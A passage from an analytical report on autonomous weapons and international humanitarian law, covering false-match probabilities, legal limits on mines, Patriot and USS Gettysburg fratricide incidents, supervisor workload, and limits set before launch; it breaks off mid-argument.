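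Suppose the commander thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a military truck is somewhere in the 2 square kilometres. If the truck is there, the munition has an even chance of finding it in each hour of searching. As in the model, wrong matches occur once every ten hours on average. At the start of the search, about 15 percent of matches would be wrong. After five hours without a match, the chance that the truck is there has fallen from 80 to 11 percent, and about 56 percent of matches would be wrong.

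The sensor and the traffic stay the same throughout this example. If the military truck could also have driven away during those five hours, an even larger share of late matches would be wrong. A helicopter crew that had searched for that long might be suspicious of a sudden match. Designers could tighten a munition's target profile as time passes, but if they mainly wanted to avoid wasting the munition, they might loosen the profile near the end of the flight.

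### Shells, loitering munitions and mines

Existing weapons can remain active for seconds or for years. Gunners fire a sensor-fuzed artillery shell at a place where they believe there are armoured vehicles. Above that place, the shell releases submunitions that scan the ground as they descend and fire at anything that matches their target profile. As a rough example, suppose a submunition scans a patch 200 metres across for ten seconds. With the truck model's rates, the chance that it wrongly matches a truck that arrives during the scan is about 1 in 230,000. If five minutes pass between the gunners' last information and the end of the scan, the chance that it wrongly matches a truck that arrives in that time is about 1 in 7,600. Most of the danger therefore comes from vehicles already there that the gunners did not know about.

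The Convention on Cluster Munitions treats such shells differently from weapons that scatter many bomblets. The ICRC notes that the convention exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each one can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. These features should prevent a submunition that finds no target from becoming a mine.

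Loitering munitions search for much longer. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a figure of up to nine hours in the air for the Harpy NG, a version of the radar-hunting Harpy. The truck model would give 9 expected wrong matches for nine hours over 20 square kilometres, but that number would be misleading for a Harpy because radars are much rarer than trucks and new ones seldom arrive. The munition may therefore meet few look-alikes in that time, but its user stops knowing who is near the radar. For this weapon, a long search may do more to weaken the judgement of proportionality than to increase the number of wrong matches.

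A mine is almost the opposite of a loitering munition, because its sensor covers only a small patch of ground but it can remain active for months or years. If the chance that a civilian steps on a particular mine is 1 percent each day, it is 26 percent over 30 days and 97 percent over a year. By then the soldiers who laid the mine may have left and the war may be over, so it can still explode when nobody would now decide to lay it.

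### How the law limits a mine's active life

Because mines last so long, states have already set legal limits on how long they may stay active. The most detailed limits are in Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement on mines and booby-traps under the CCW, and apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. At least 90 percent of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up that makes it stop working, such as a battery that runs out, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

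The same limits apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines, unless the mines are in a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. An army may thus replace the time limit with control over who enters the area. Article 36 notes that this alternative can fail, because fences fall apart and the people watching them may have to flee.

Under the protocol, scattered anti-vehicle mines must, as far as is feasible, stop working once they no longer serve the military purpose for which an army placed them. The protocol sets no fixed number of days. The ICRC recommends a very similar rule for autonomous weapons that their users cannot monitor and deactivate. This rule ties how long a weapon operates more closely to the reason for the attack than a fixed number of days does, but someone still has to predict when the purpose will end and set the mechanism that stops the weapon in advance.

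Amended Protocol II shows that states can agree on a number of days and an acceptable failure rate, neither of which is in the GGE's text on autonomous weapons. The protocol's numbers would be of little use for munitions in the air, since thirty days is eighty times as long as the Harpy NG can fly. A time limit also does not enable an anti-personnel mine to distinguish a child from a soldier, and most states decided that the protocol's restrictions were insufficient and banned these mines altogether in 1997.

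An older treaty, a Hague convention of 1907, measures time differently, starting from the loss of control. A free-floating contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, however long it has been in the water. This is closer to the real concern than counting from the day the mine was laid, but the rule works only if people can tell when control has ended.

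### What counts as one attack?

The rules on proportionality and precautions apply to each "attack", so the size of an attack determines how many engagements a single judgement may cover. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition sets no limit on time or area, a gap that worried Roff and Moyes.

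Suppose an armed drone may strike up to eight trucks in six hours over 20 square kilometres. If the whole mission counts as one attack, the commander makes a single judgement at launch that covers up to eight engagements, without knowing where any of them will happen. If each engagement counts as a separate attack, each one has to be lawful on its own.

The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation. Seven useful strikes on empty roads therefore cannot make up for an eighth that kills many people for little advantage. Oddly, this also means that nobody knows at launch how many attacks have just begun.

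Boulanin and colleagues also say the attack begins when the weapon is activated. From that moment, they argue, anyone in the area who fits the profile is directly endangered, even if the weapon has not detected them yet. A 1982 survey by a society of military lawyers similarly found a general feeling that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers someone. Amended Protocol II likewise applies several rules at the moment soldiers lay a mine.

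On a rival interpretation, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The judgement would then concern a real object in a known place, but no person is involved by then. Boulanin and colleagues report the objection that an act can count as an attack even if its consequences never follow. Launching the weapon could therefore be an attack even if it finds nothing.

Military advantage can arguably be assessed across several strikes together. The ICRC lists ten states, among them France, Germany and the United Kingdom, that would assess it from the attack "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". Destroying one radar may achieve little if the radars around it survive, while destroying all of them may open the way for aircraft. The ICRC accepts a combined assessment for loitering weapons that attack radars as part of one operation against an air-defence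 system, but insists that the attack as a whole must be finite and have defined limits, and that the strikes must be connected. If a drone attacks any military truck it comes across, its user has to weigh the advantage of each strike separately.

Even when the strikes are connected, this argument concerns only the military advantage. The user can know how destroying eight radars would help the air force without knowing who is near the third one. The user still needs some basis for estimating the civilian harm at each place.

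The First Additional Protocol forbids attackers from bombarding several clearly separated military objectives in a town as if they were a single objective, and Amended Protocol II applies the same rule to mines. The rule concerns the distance between objectives in populated places, not the time between strikes, so it would not stop an army from treating a week of strikes along one road as a single attack.

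Treating one mission as several attacks in law does not by itself reduce the risk. If lawyers counted the six-hour mission in the truck model as twelve half-hour attacks, the expected number of wrong matches would still be 6. That number would fall only if someone checked the area again between attacks and could change or stop the mission. Smaller attacks are useful because they give people a legal reason to make that check.

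Jensen disputes that a person has to make the judgement. He argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not specify who or what must carry it out, and that future weapons may do it as well as people or better. In his view, the legal standard should be the best possible application of the rules, whether or not a human could achieve it. A long mission could then contain many attacks, and the weapon could assess each one using readings a second old, which might be more useful than a commander's memory of the scene from six hours earlier.

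One reply relies on the wording of the rules, which apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC takes this to mean that people must make the assessment themselves. Jensen answers that the phrase includes commanders who order autonomous weapons into battle, so people remain accountable even if the weapon does the analysis. His answer does not show that the weapon's analysis would be adequate.

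Fresh readings help only with facts the weapon can sense. A radar-hunting munition can detect that a radar is transmitting now, but its receiver cannot detect that families have moved into the building next to the radar or that the two sides have agreed on a truce. Jensen's argument is about what weapons may be able to do in the future, so it offers little support for launching a weapon today that only compares signals with a library.

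### Open sea and empty desert

In some places a weapon can run for a long time without much added risk. Suppose one civilian truck arrives per 1,000 square kilometres of desert per hour, and the false-match rate is still 1 percent. A six-hour search over 20 square kilometres then has about a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong match, compared with 99.8 percent at the earlier rate of arrivals. The desert search would have to cover the same 20 square kilometres for 250 hours, or more than ten days, to carry the same risk as a half-hour search over 2 square kilometres at the earlier rate.

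Much the same can be true of a weapon that searches for warships on an empty sea, because such targets are distinctive and stable. Boulanin and colleagues accept that users may sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching such a profile is a military objective, provided they are reasonably certain this will stay true while the weapon operates. They say that greater distance in time and space generally increases unpredictability, but that the size of the increase depends on the weapon and the environment.

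Parts of the open sea are busy, though. Merchant ships follow regular routes and fishing boats gather where the fish are, so a commander can learn little about traffic in one strait from the average for a whole ocean. Deserts also have roads, wells and smuggling routes. Some of the user's knowledge goes out of date in the same way everywhere. A new ceasefire, for example, protects a warship in mid-ocean as much as a truck outside a town.

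Time and area measure how long, and over how much ground, a sensor reading can trigger a strike. The user needs to know how many objects resembling targets the weapon will encounter and how much the scene will have changed since someone last examined it, and time and area are only proxies for these. A one-hour limit may therefore be too long for a market town and unnecessarily short for an empty sea.

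Limits on time and area are useful stand-ins because the user can set them exactly, while the rate of arrivals is always an estimate. Suppose the commander in the desert has underestimated the traffic by a factor of 100 because refugees have started to use the route. A half-hour search over 2 square kilometres would still have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong match. For a 250-hour search over 20 square kilometres, the chance would rise from 5 percent to more than 99 percent.

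## Can a human supervisor stop a wrong attack in time?

A human supervisor can stop a wrong attack only if they have a working link to the weapon, enough time, a way to check the target independently of the weapon, and the willingness to overrule it. These conditions are hardest to meet in clutter, where a veto would be most useful. In principle, supervision solves the problem of information going out of date during a long mission. A supervisor watching the crossroads outside the town on a live camera can see the farmers arrive and call off the attack.

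### What a useful veto needs

The conditions are easy to state:

- *A working link.* The supervisor has to receive data from the weapon, and the order to stop has to reach it.
- *Enough time.* The supervisor must notice the alert, understand it, decide and send the order before the strike.
- *Independent information.* If the screen shows only the weapon's own label for an object, the supervisor can repeat the weapon's judgement but cannot check it.
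- *Willingness to overrule.* The supervisor must be prepared to act on doubt, even when the weapon is usually right and hesitation could be fatal.

A veto works only if all four conditions hold at once. If each held in 90 percent of attacks and they failed independently, all four would hold in only about 66 percent. In practice they often fail together, because a broken data link also cuts off outside information.

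Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, propose a similar list from their study of air defence. Operators need to understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses. They also need to understand the situation around them and be able to scrutinise the system's choices, and they should be able to abort the use of force. Including known weaknesses is a useful addition, because a supervisor who knows that the software confuses two kinds of truck knows which alerts to doubt.

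Clutter makes every condition harder to meet. Buildings block radio signals, and look-alikes produce more alerts. A second camera may not help if the civilian truck looks like a military one. The effect on willingness is less direct, because it depends on what the supervisor is used to. In the desert example, the weapon made about 180 correct matches for every wrong one, so a supervisor there would learn to accept its matches. That habit would be dangerous if the same supervisor then moved to the town, where 94 percent of matches were wrong.

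### A time budget for one supervisor

Suppose an armed drone alerts its supervisor when a truck matches its target profile, then strikes 30 seconds later unless the supervisor stops it. The supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice the alert and open the picture, 10 to compare it with other information, and 5 to decide and send the order. That leaves 10 seconds. But if two drones send alerts at the same moment, the supervisor finishes handling the second after 40 seconds, which is 10 seconds too late.

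Clutter and scale determine how often this happens. A drone that took five hours to examine all the trucks in the earlier town would raise about six alerts an hour. Suppose one supervisor watches several such drones, each over a similar town, and skips any alert that it is already too late to review. If alerts arrive at random, a standard queueing calculation gives

share reviewed in time = exp(10r) / (1 + 20r × exp(10r)),

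where r is the average number of alerts per second.

| Drones per supervisor | Alerts per hour | Share of time spent reviewing | Alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3% | 2% |
| 10 | 60 | 28% | 15% |
| 30 | 180 | 62% | 38% |

The supervisor of ten drones has nothing to review more than 70 percent of the time, but still misses about one alert in seven because alerts sometimes bunch together. An army that looked only at the average workload might conclude that this person could supervise more drones. Because of the missed alerts, about nine strikes an hour would go ahead without review, and eight or nine of them would hit civilian trucks. If the supervisor also failed to stop one in ten of the strikes on civilian trucks that they did review, the drones would hit about five more an hour.

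The calculation leaves out fatigue, and it assumes that one alert does not make another more likely. A convoy of ten identical civilian trucks could set off ten alerts at once, and the supervisor would have time to review only one. A single order that halts every drone would help, provided the supervisor was willing to call off attacks on real targets too.

If the drones needed approval before each strike, the supervisor would miss just as many alerts, but the drones would hold fire, so the result would be missed targets rather than dead civilians. The supervisor could still approve a wrong target, but a late response would no longer let a wrong strike go ahead.

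### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of this kind involve Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, though the crew can still abort its missile in flight.

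A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft, and Hawley says its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The aircraft was returning from a mission and had just begun descending towards its base. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them.

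The crew checked the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a coded radio signal, and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

The inquiry board found that the Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, and that the cockpit gave no warning. The battery could send the encrypted signal but lacked the codes for an unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF had failed, but the board counted their absence as a contributory factor.

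Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also too broad, so the target profile matched too many look-alikes. The criteria drew on the many types available worldwide, and the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew had little else to go on, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and its only contact with headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew worked apart from headquarters, though people still launched the missile.

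The minute the crew had might have been enough. According to the board, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, put more weight on the failed IFF. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command's investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes. It made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The commander who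 reviewed the board's work added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

### A safeguard that failed eleven days later

After the loss of the Tornado, American commanders tried to make time for a second look. Hawley reports that they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

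On 2 April, Patriot missiles nonetheless shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were tracking the same hostile missile.

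This is the problem of shared errors described earlier, extended to human supervisors. Two batteries of the same type gave the same result, and the people in charge took that as confirmation. Calling whoever was directing the jets might have been a better check than consulting a third Patriot battery.

According to the Central Command summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But in Hawley's account, the tactical director in charge there ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending to prepare to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The director had either forgotten that the order would do this or never knew. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference involving radar, while the published summary does not explain the mistake.

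If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because the person who gave the order used "ready" to mean preparation, but "ready" allowed the machine to fire. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the recommendation was unfair and that the board judged with hindsight.

### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, treated the shootdowns as a problem of the whole system. It also credited Patriot with engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, none of which caused damage or deaths. But during the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

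*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which nine hit missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. The two errors were about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties, but 18 percent of the engagements. This is the same base-rate effect as in a town, because coalition sorties far outnumbered the missiles engaged.

Given the same numbers, an aircraft's failure to reply to IFF is weak evidence that it is hostile. If the equipment had failed on only 1 percent of the coalition's flights, about 410 friendly flights would still have given no reply, compared with nine enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. IFF is even less useful on the ground, because civilian trucks and pedestrians carry nothing that could reply.

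The board also reviewed a third incident from the same campaign, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) identifies the aircraft as an F-16 and reports no injuries.

The board thought Patriot's largely automatic protocol would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. It recommended a protocol with more operator oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix the IFF, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft and improve information sharing between air defence systems. By December 2004, the Army had added satellite radio links at Patriot battalion command posts and software that identified and classified aircraft better.

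### Why the crews trusted the machine

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry files, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. In his 2007 report, Hawley blames *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

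He traces this bias to decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. Instructors drilled routines, and units often put inexperienced people in key posts. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

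Hawley's diagnosis is plausible, but he made it after the event and without a comparison group, so it doesn't show how often a more sceptical crew would have held fire. The Tornado met every criterion the crew had been given, and even a crew that distrusted the computer might have fired when it had a minute to decide and a missile appeared to be heading for it.

An experiment can separate the effect of advice from the other pressures in a control room. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task and varied whether the recommendation came from a human or an AI decision aid. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and participants'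 overconfidence also mattered.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to an AI system could make them trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they chose wrongly. The researchers also could not randomly assign AI knowledge, so something else about the more knowledgeable participants may explain part of the pattern. The study is better evidence that people differ in how they use advice than of how often a trained crew would accept a false match.

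### How automation changed the operator's job

Bode and Watts argue that Patriot is part of a wider pattern. They catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems and looked closely at failures in which four systems shot down civilian or military aircraft. As designers gave more tasks to machines over several decades, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. Bode and Watts describe the operator's remaining role as "minimal but impossibly complex".

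Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, explains that operators tend to have either too little to do or too much. Because the machine does nearly everything, they have nothing useful to do for long periods. They must then make a complex judgment about whether the machine is right and act on it, often within a couple of seconds. An operator who hasn't been following the earlier tracks is poorly placed to judge the one that matters.

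Bode and Watts also worry about the standard this sets. They think the long use of air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries operate, has made a reduced human role seem appropriate without any government arguing for it. Diplomats in Geneva could then agree on "human control" while their armed forces already accept a supervisor with two seconds to act as an example of it.

The detailed cases are all disasters, so they cannot show how often supervision fails. When an operator prevents a wrong engagement, there is usually no wreckage and no inquiry. The cases do show that a person can be formally in charge and still have little chance of noticing a mistake.

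More human involvement doesn't guarantee a better result. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The data link between ships and aircraft had been out for about three hours, and the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been unreliable for weeks. Crew members on watch thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown".

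The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Someone had called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, too late to stop either missile.

The case shows how long an order to stop can take to arrive, even after the people in danger have reported the mistake. It doesn't show whether an autonomous weapon would have done better or worse, because people decided to fire. According to Janes, the Navy's stated causes included too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the carrier group, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. A supervisor therefore has to be able to challenge colleagues as well as a machine.

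### When the missile is seconds away

Some missiles arrive too fast for a supervisor to veto a defensive shot. If a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away flying at 300 metres per second, the crew has 50 seconds before impact. At three times that speed, they have about 17 seconds, which is less than the supervisor in the time budget needed for a single alert. The ship also has to fire well before impact, so requiring approval for every shot could get the crew killed.

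At the GGE session that ended on 4 September 2026, Singapore objected to a proposed amendment under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. According to the unofficial United Nations transcript, Singapore said that constant human control seemed to contradict the very idea of autonomy, and that with threats seconds away, a person was unlikely to have the "cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully".

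Israel also said people might exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating parameters, the mission plan and the decision to activate it, without supervising every stage. The ICRC's focus on effects is compatible with much of this view. Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural".

Singapore's objection is convincing for a ship under missile attack on the open sea. The supervisor can do little there, but there is also little else for the weapon to hit. The objection is much less convincing for a munition that spends six hours searching for trucks, because waiting another minute before a strike would rarely endanger anyone on the side that launched it. The case for leaving people out depends on the speed of the threat, so it does not extend to every autonomous weapon.

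Supervision is difficult when threats arrive quickly in cluttered airspace. The Army used Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles because they leave too little time for a person to manage each step, but in Iraq many friendly aircraft were flying in the same airspace. A commander there had to weigh the risk of stopping a missile too late against the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Safe corridors and tighter target profiles can reduce the risk to aircraft, even though they don't help the supervisor react faster. A ban on automatic fire would leave people on the ground exposed to missiles.

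Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They would instead have people command, much as in mission command, where a commander sets the aim and the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to choose how to act. This describes the commander's position more realistically when a veto is impossible. But they note that such trust depends on the subordinate's competence at the assigned task. Patriot's crews trusted their system, which had an excellent record against missiles but was less competent at telling missiles from friendly jets.

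### Drones that lose their link

An attack drone may be slow enough to supervise, but its operator can lose contact with it. Enemy jamming, a hill or a row of buildings can cut the radio link. Designers can make the drone abort when this happens, but the enemy could then defeat it with a jammer. Designers therefore have a strong reason to let software finish the attack, which makes the drone more autonomous just when its operator can no longer supervise it.

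Much depends on what the software does after the link fails. In one version, the drone keeps following a particular tank that the operator marked on the video. A person has chosen the target, so under the definition used here the drone is closer to a guided missile than to a Harpy. If it is 500 metres away when the link fails and flies at 25 metres per second, it is unsupervised for 20 seconds. In that time the tracker may still drift from the tank to a tractor beside it, and nobody can correct it.

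In another version, a drone that loses its radio link looks for any object that matches its target profile. It then becomes an autonomous weapon and may search for many minutes. It would be a "human on the loop" system only while the radio worked. Before launching it into an area with heavy jamming, a commander would have to judge the attack as if there were no supervisor.

Outsiders struggle to tell which version an army has used, because a video of a drone hitting a tank looks much the same whether an operator steered the drone to the end, marked the tank beforehand or left the software to find one. An investigator would need the drone's settings or its recorded data.

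This uncertainty affects claims about Ukraine. Bode notes that loitering munitions have made headlines there, and that most manufacturers say their products have a human in or on the loop, although many also hint that the weapons could attack without one. In November 2026, A News reported that armed forces were adding autonomous capabilities to more of their systems, but that public information did not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks. A joint statement by campaigners, which Human Rights Watch (2026) published that month, refers to growing reports that armed forces are testing, integrating and deploying autonomous weapons, but it doesn't identify a particular attack. Such statements support concern about where the technology is going, but they don't verify that a drone in Ukraine selected its own target in 2025 or 2026.

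The most famous earlier case is also uncertain. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya described the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, as a lethal autonomous weapon. According to Bode's summary of the report, forces affiliated with the Libyan government used it in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. The panel wrote that the weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, but it did not document a specific strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or attribute a specific death to one.

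STM, the manufacturer, replied that an operator carries out the drone's missions in full. Bode points out that the company had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertisement is evidence that the drone could operate autonomously, or at least that STM wanted buyers to believe it could, but not of which mode anyone used in Libya.

Software that only recommends targets to people, such as Project Maven, is not an autonomous weapon. If its link fails, the recommendation doesn't arrive and no attack follows. Its users can still approve targets too readily, especially if they have only seconds for each one, so automation bias matters as much for them as for a weapon's supervisor. Evidence that an army uses such software doesn't show whether it also uses autonomous weapons.

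Whether anyone has successfully fielded a "fully autonomous" weapon depends partly on how the term is defined, and Hepworth and colleagues point out that no standard is universally accepted. Under the definition used here, the Phalanx gun has qualified since 1980, even with a supervisor beside it. A narrower definition would cover only weapons that reliably find their own targets among civilians, with no one able to intervene. Under that definition, it is reasonable to doubt that any army has successfully fielded one, because neither the Libyan case nor the public claims about Ukraine show that it has.

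## Can limits set before launch count as control?

Limits set before launch can count as control if, during the time the weapon is active, little is likely to happen that its users would have wanted to react to. Users can often set such limits in a quiet area they know well, but usually not in a town, unless they come close to choosing the target themselves. The question matters most when a supervisor cannot help, either because the radio link has failed or because alerts come too fast, since people then have only the control they built into the attack beforehand.

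### What people can limit

In their 2020 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into three families:

- *Controls on the weapon's parameters of use* restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and with what effect. They include fail-safe mechanisms that make the weapon stop, destroy itself or return if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area.
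- *Controls on the environment* keep civilians and look-alikes away from the weapon. On land this may mean fences and warning signs. At sea and in the air, armed forces can declare a zone and warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay out.
- *Controls through human–machine interaction* let people supervise the weapon, veto a strike or switch the weapon off.

In an August 2021 statement to the GGE, the ICRC divided the same measures into four kinds of limit. It proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, for example allowing use only where no civilians are present. The fourth kind was a requirement for human–machine interaction that allows effective supervision and timely deactivation.

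Users can set the parameters and sometimes prepare the environment before launch, but they can only supervise afterwards. Each limit addresses a different way of losing control.

| Limit | What it helps with | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | A profile that matches many things that are unlawful to attack | Civilians near a real target; crews who surrender |
| Duration | Knowledge that goes out of date during the search | Look-alikes that were there from the start |
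| Area | Ground that nobody has examined | Changes inside the area after the last look |
| Number of engagements | An error that repeats | The first error |
| Size of the warhead | Harm to people near the point of impact | A strike on the wrong object |
| Fail-safe stop | A weapon that malfunctions or strays | Mistakes by a weapon that works as designed |
| Situation of use | Civilians and look-alikes in the area | People who miss the warning or get past the fence |
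| Supervision | Changes that nobody foresaw | Strikes when the link fails or time runs out |

Boulanin and colleagues expect most attacks to need all three families, with stricter limits of one kind where another is weak. For instance, a crew facing many missiles at once cannot supervise each shot, so it needs tighter limits on targets and surroundings. They warn that control over the environment can also fail, as it did with the signs and fences around minefields.

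### How far each limit reduces wrong matches

The earlier model of arriving trucks gives a rough comparison. It starts with a munition that searches 20 square kilometres for six hours. Civilian trucks arrive at 5 per square kilometre per hour, and the munition wrongly matches 1 percent of them.

| Change to the mission | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 99.8% |
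| Time cut to half an hour | 0.5 | 39% |
| Area cut to 2 square kilometres | 0.6 | 45% |
| False-match rate cut to 0.1% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Time and area both cut | 0.05 | 5% |
| Time, area and false-match rate all cut | 0.005 | 0.5% |

No single cut makes the mission safe, but combining cuts multiplies their effects. A cap of one engagement limits the number of wrong strikes. If no military truck turns up first, the chance of a wrong strike is still 99.8 percent, but the munition cannot make five more.

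The expected number of wrong strikes would also fall to 0.6 if a supervisor stopped nine in ten of them, or if a roadblock turned back nine in ten civilian trucks. These measures are not equally reliable. Users can set a timer exactly, but to be 95 percent confident that the false-match rate is below 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 independent examples of civilian trucks with no false matches, in surroundings like those of the attack. A roadblock works only while soldiers hold it, and attackers can rarely put one behind enemy lines.

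Limits on time and area reduce the number of wrong matches without changing the share of matches that are wrong, a weakness the table doesn't show. Suppose one military truck arrives for every 50 civilian ones, and the munition matches 90 percent of the military trucks. On the full mission it makes an average of 10.8 correct matches and 6 wrong ones, so 36 percent are wrong. With time and area both cut, it makes 0.09 correct matches and 0.05 wrong ones, and 36 percent are still wrong. The restricted mission endangers fewer civilians mainly because the munition rarely strikes anything. Cutting the false-match rate to 0.1 percent on the full mission would lower the share of wrong matches to about 5 percent.

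Tight limits on time and area are far more useful if the commander knows where the targets are. Suppose a drone has just seen three military trucks and no civilian ones in the chosen 2 square kilometres. In half an hour, the munition would then make an average of about 2.7 correct matches and 0.05 wrong ones, so only about 2 percent of its matches would be wrong. But the commander would also have come much closer to selecting those three trucks personally.

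### Why restrict targets to objects that are military by nature?

Restricting the type of target can change the share of matches that are wrong, as well as their number. The ICRC wants states to allow autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Objects that are lawful targets only because of their use, purpose or location, such as a bus carrying soldiers, can become civilian again before the strike. The ICRC considers this risk significantly lower for objects that are military by nature.

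The restriction therefore keeps the user's judgement at launch valid for longer. By contrast, Boulanin and colleagues write that a user who activates a weapon against bridges cannot assume each bridge will remain a lawful target throughout the operation, unless someone controls the surroundings in real time.

The choice of target type can also reduce the number of look-alikes. Suppose the munition in the model searches for tanks instead of trucks, and its main look-alikes, farm and construction machines, arrive at one-hundredth the rate of civilian trucks. Over the full 20 square kilometres and six hours, the expected number of wrong matches falls from 6 to 0.06, and the chance of at least one falls to about 6 percent. That is nearly as good as cutting both time and area, and the munition can still search the full area for all six hours.

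"Military by nature" is a legal category, though, and the weapon still needs a target profile that corresponds to it. A truck built for an army is arguably military by nature, but a profile based on its shape and heat would match many civilian trucks. The restriction also does not protect civilians beside a tank, or its crew if they are trying to surrender. Boulanin and colleagues note that ethical concerns about leaving life-and-death decisions to machines may extend to the people inside a targeted vehicle.

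Armies would lose some options under this restriction, such as sending an autonomous weapon against any bridge that enemy troops might use. They could still attack a particular bridge with a weapon whose target a person selects. Earlier versions of the GGE Chair's text contained the restriction, but the draft before the group's last session did not, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

### Wood's case for control in advance

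Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can keep meaningful control over a weapon even if nobody can watch or stop it after launch. His argument has four premises:

1. Machines do not decide anything. They carry out processes that people set in motion, so control depends on whether a strike follows from a person's choice.
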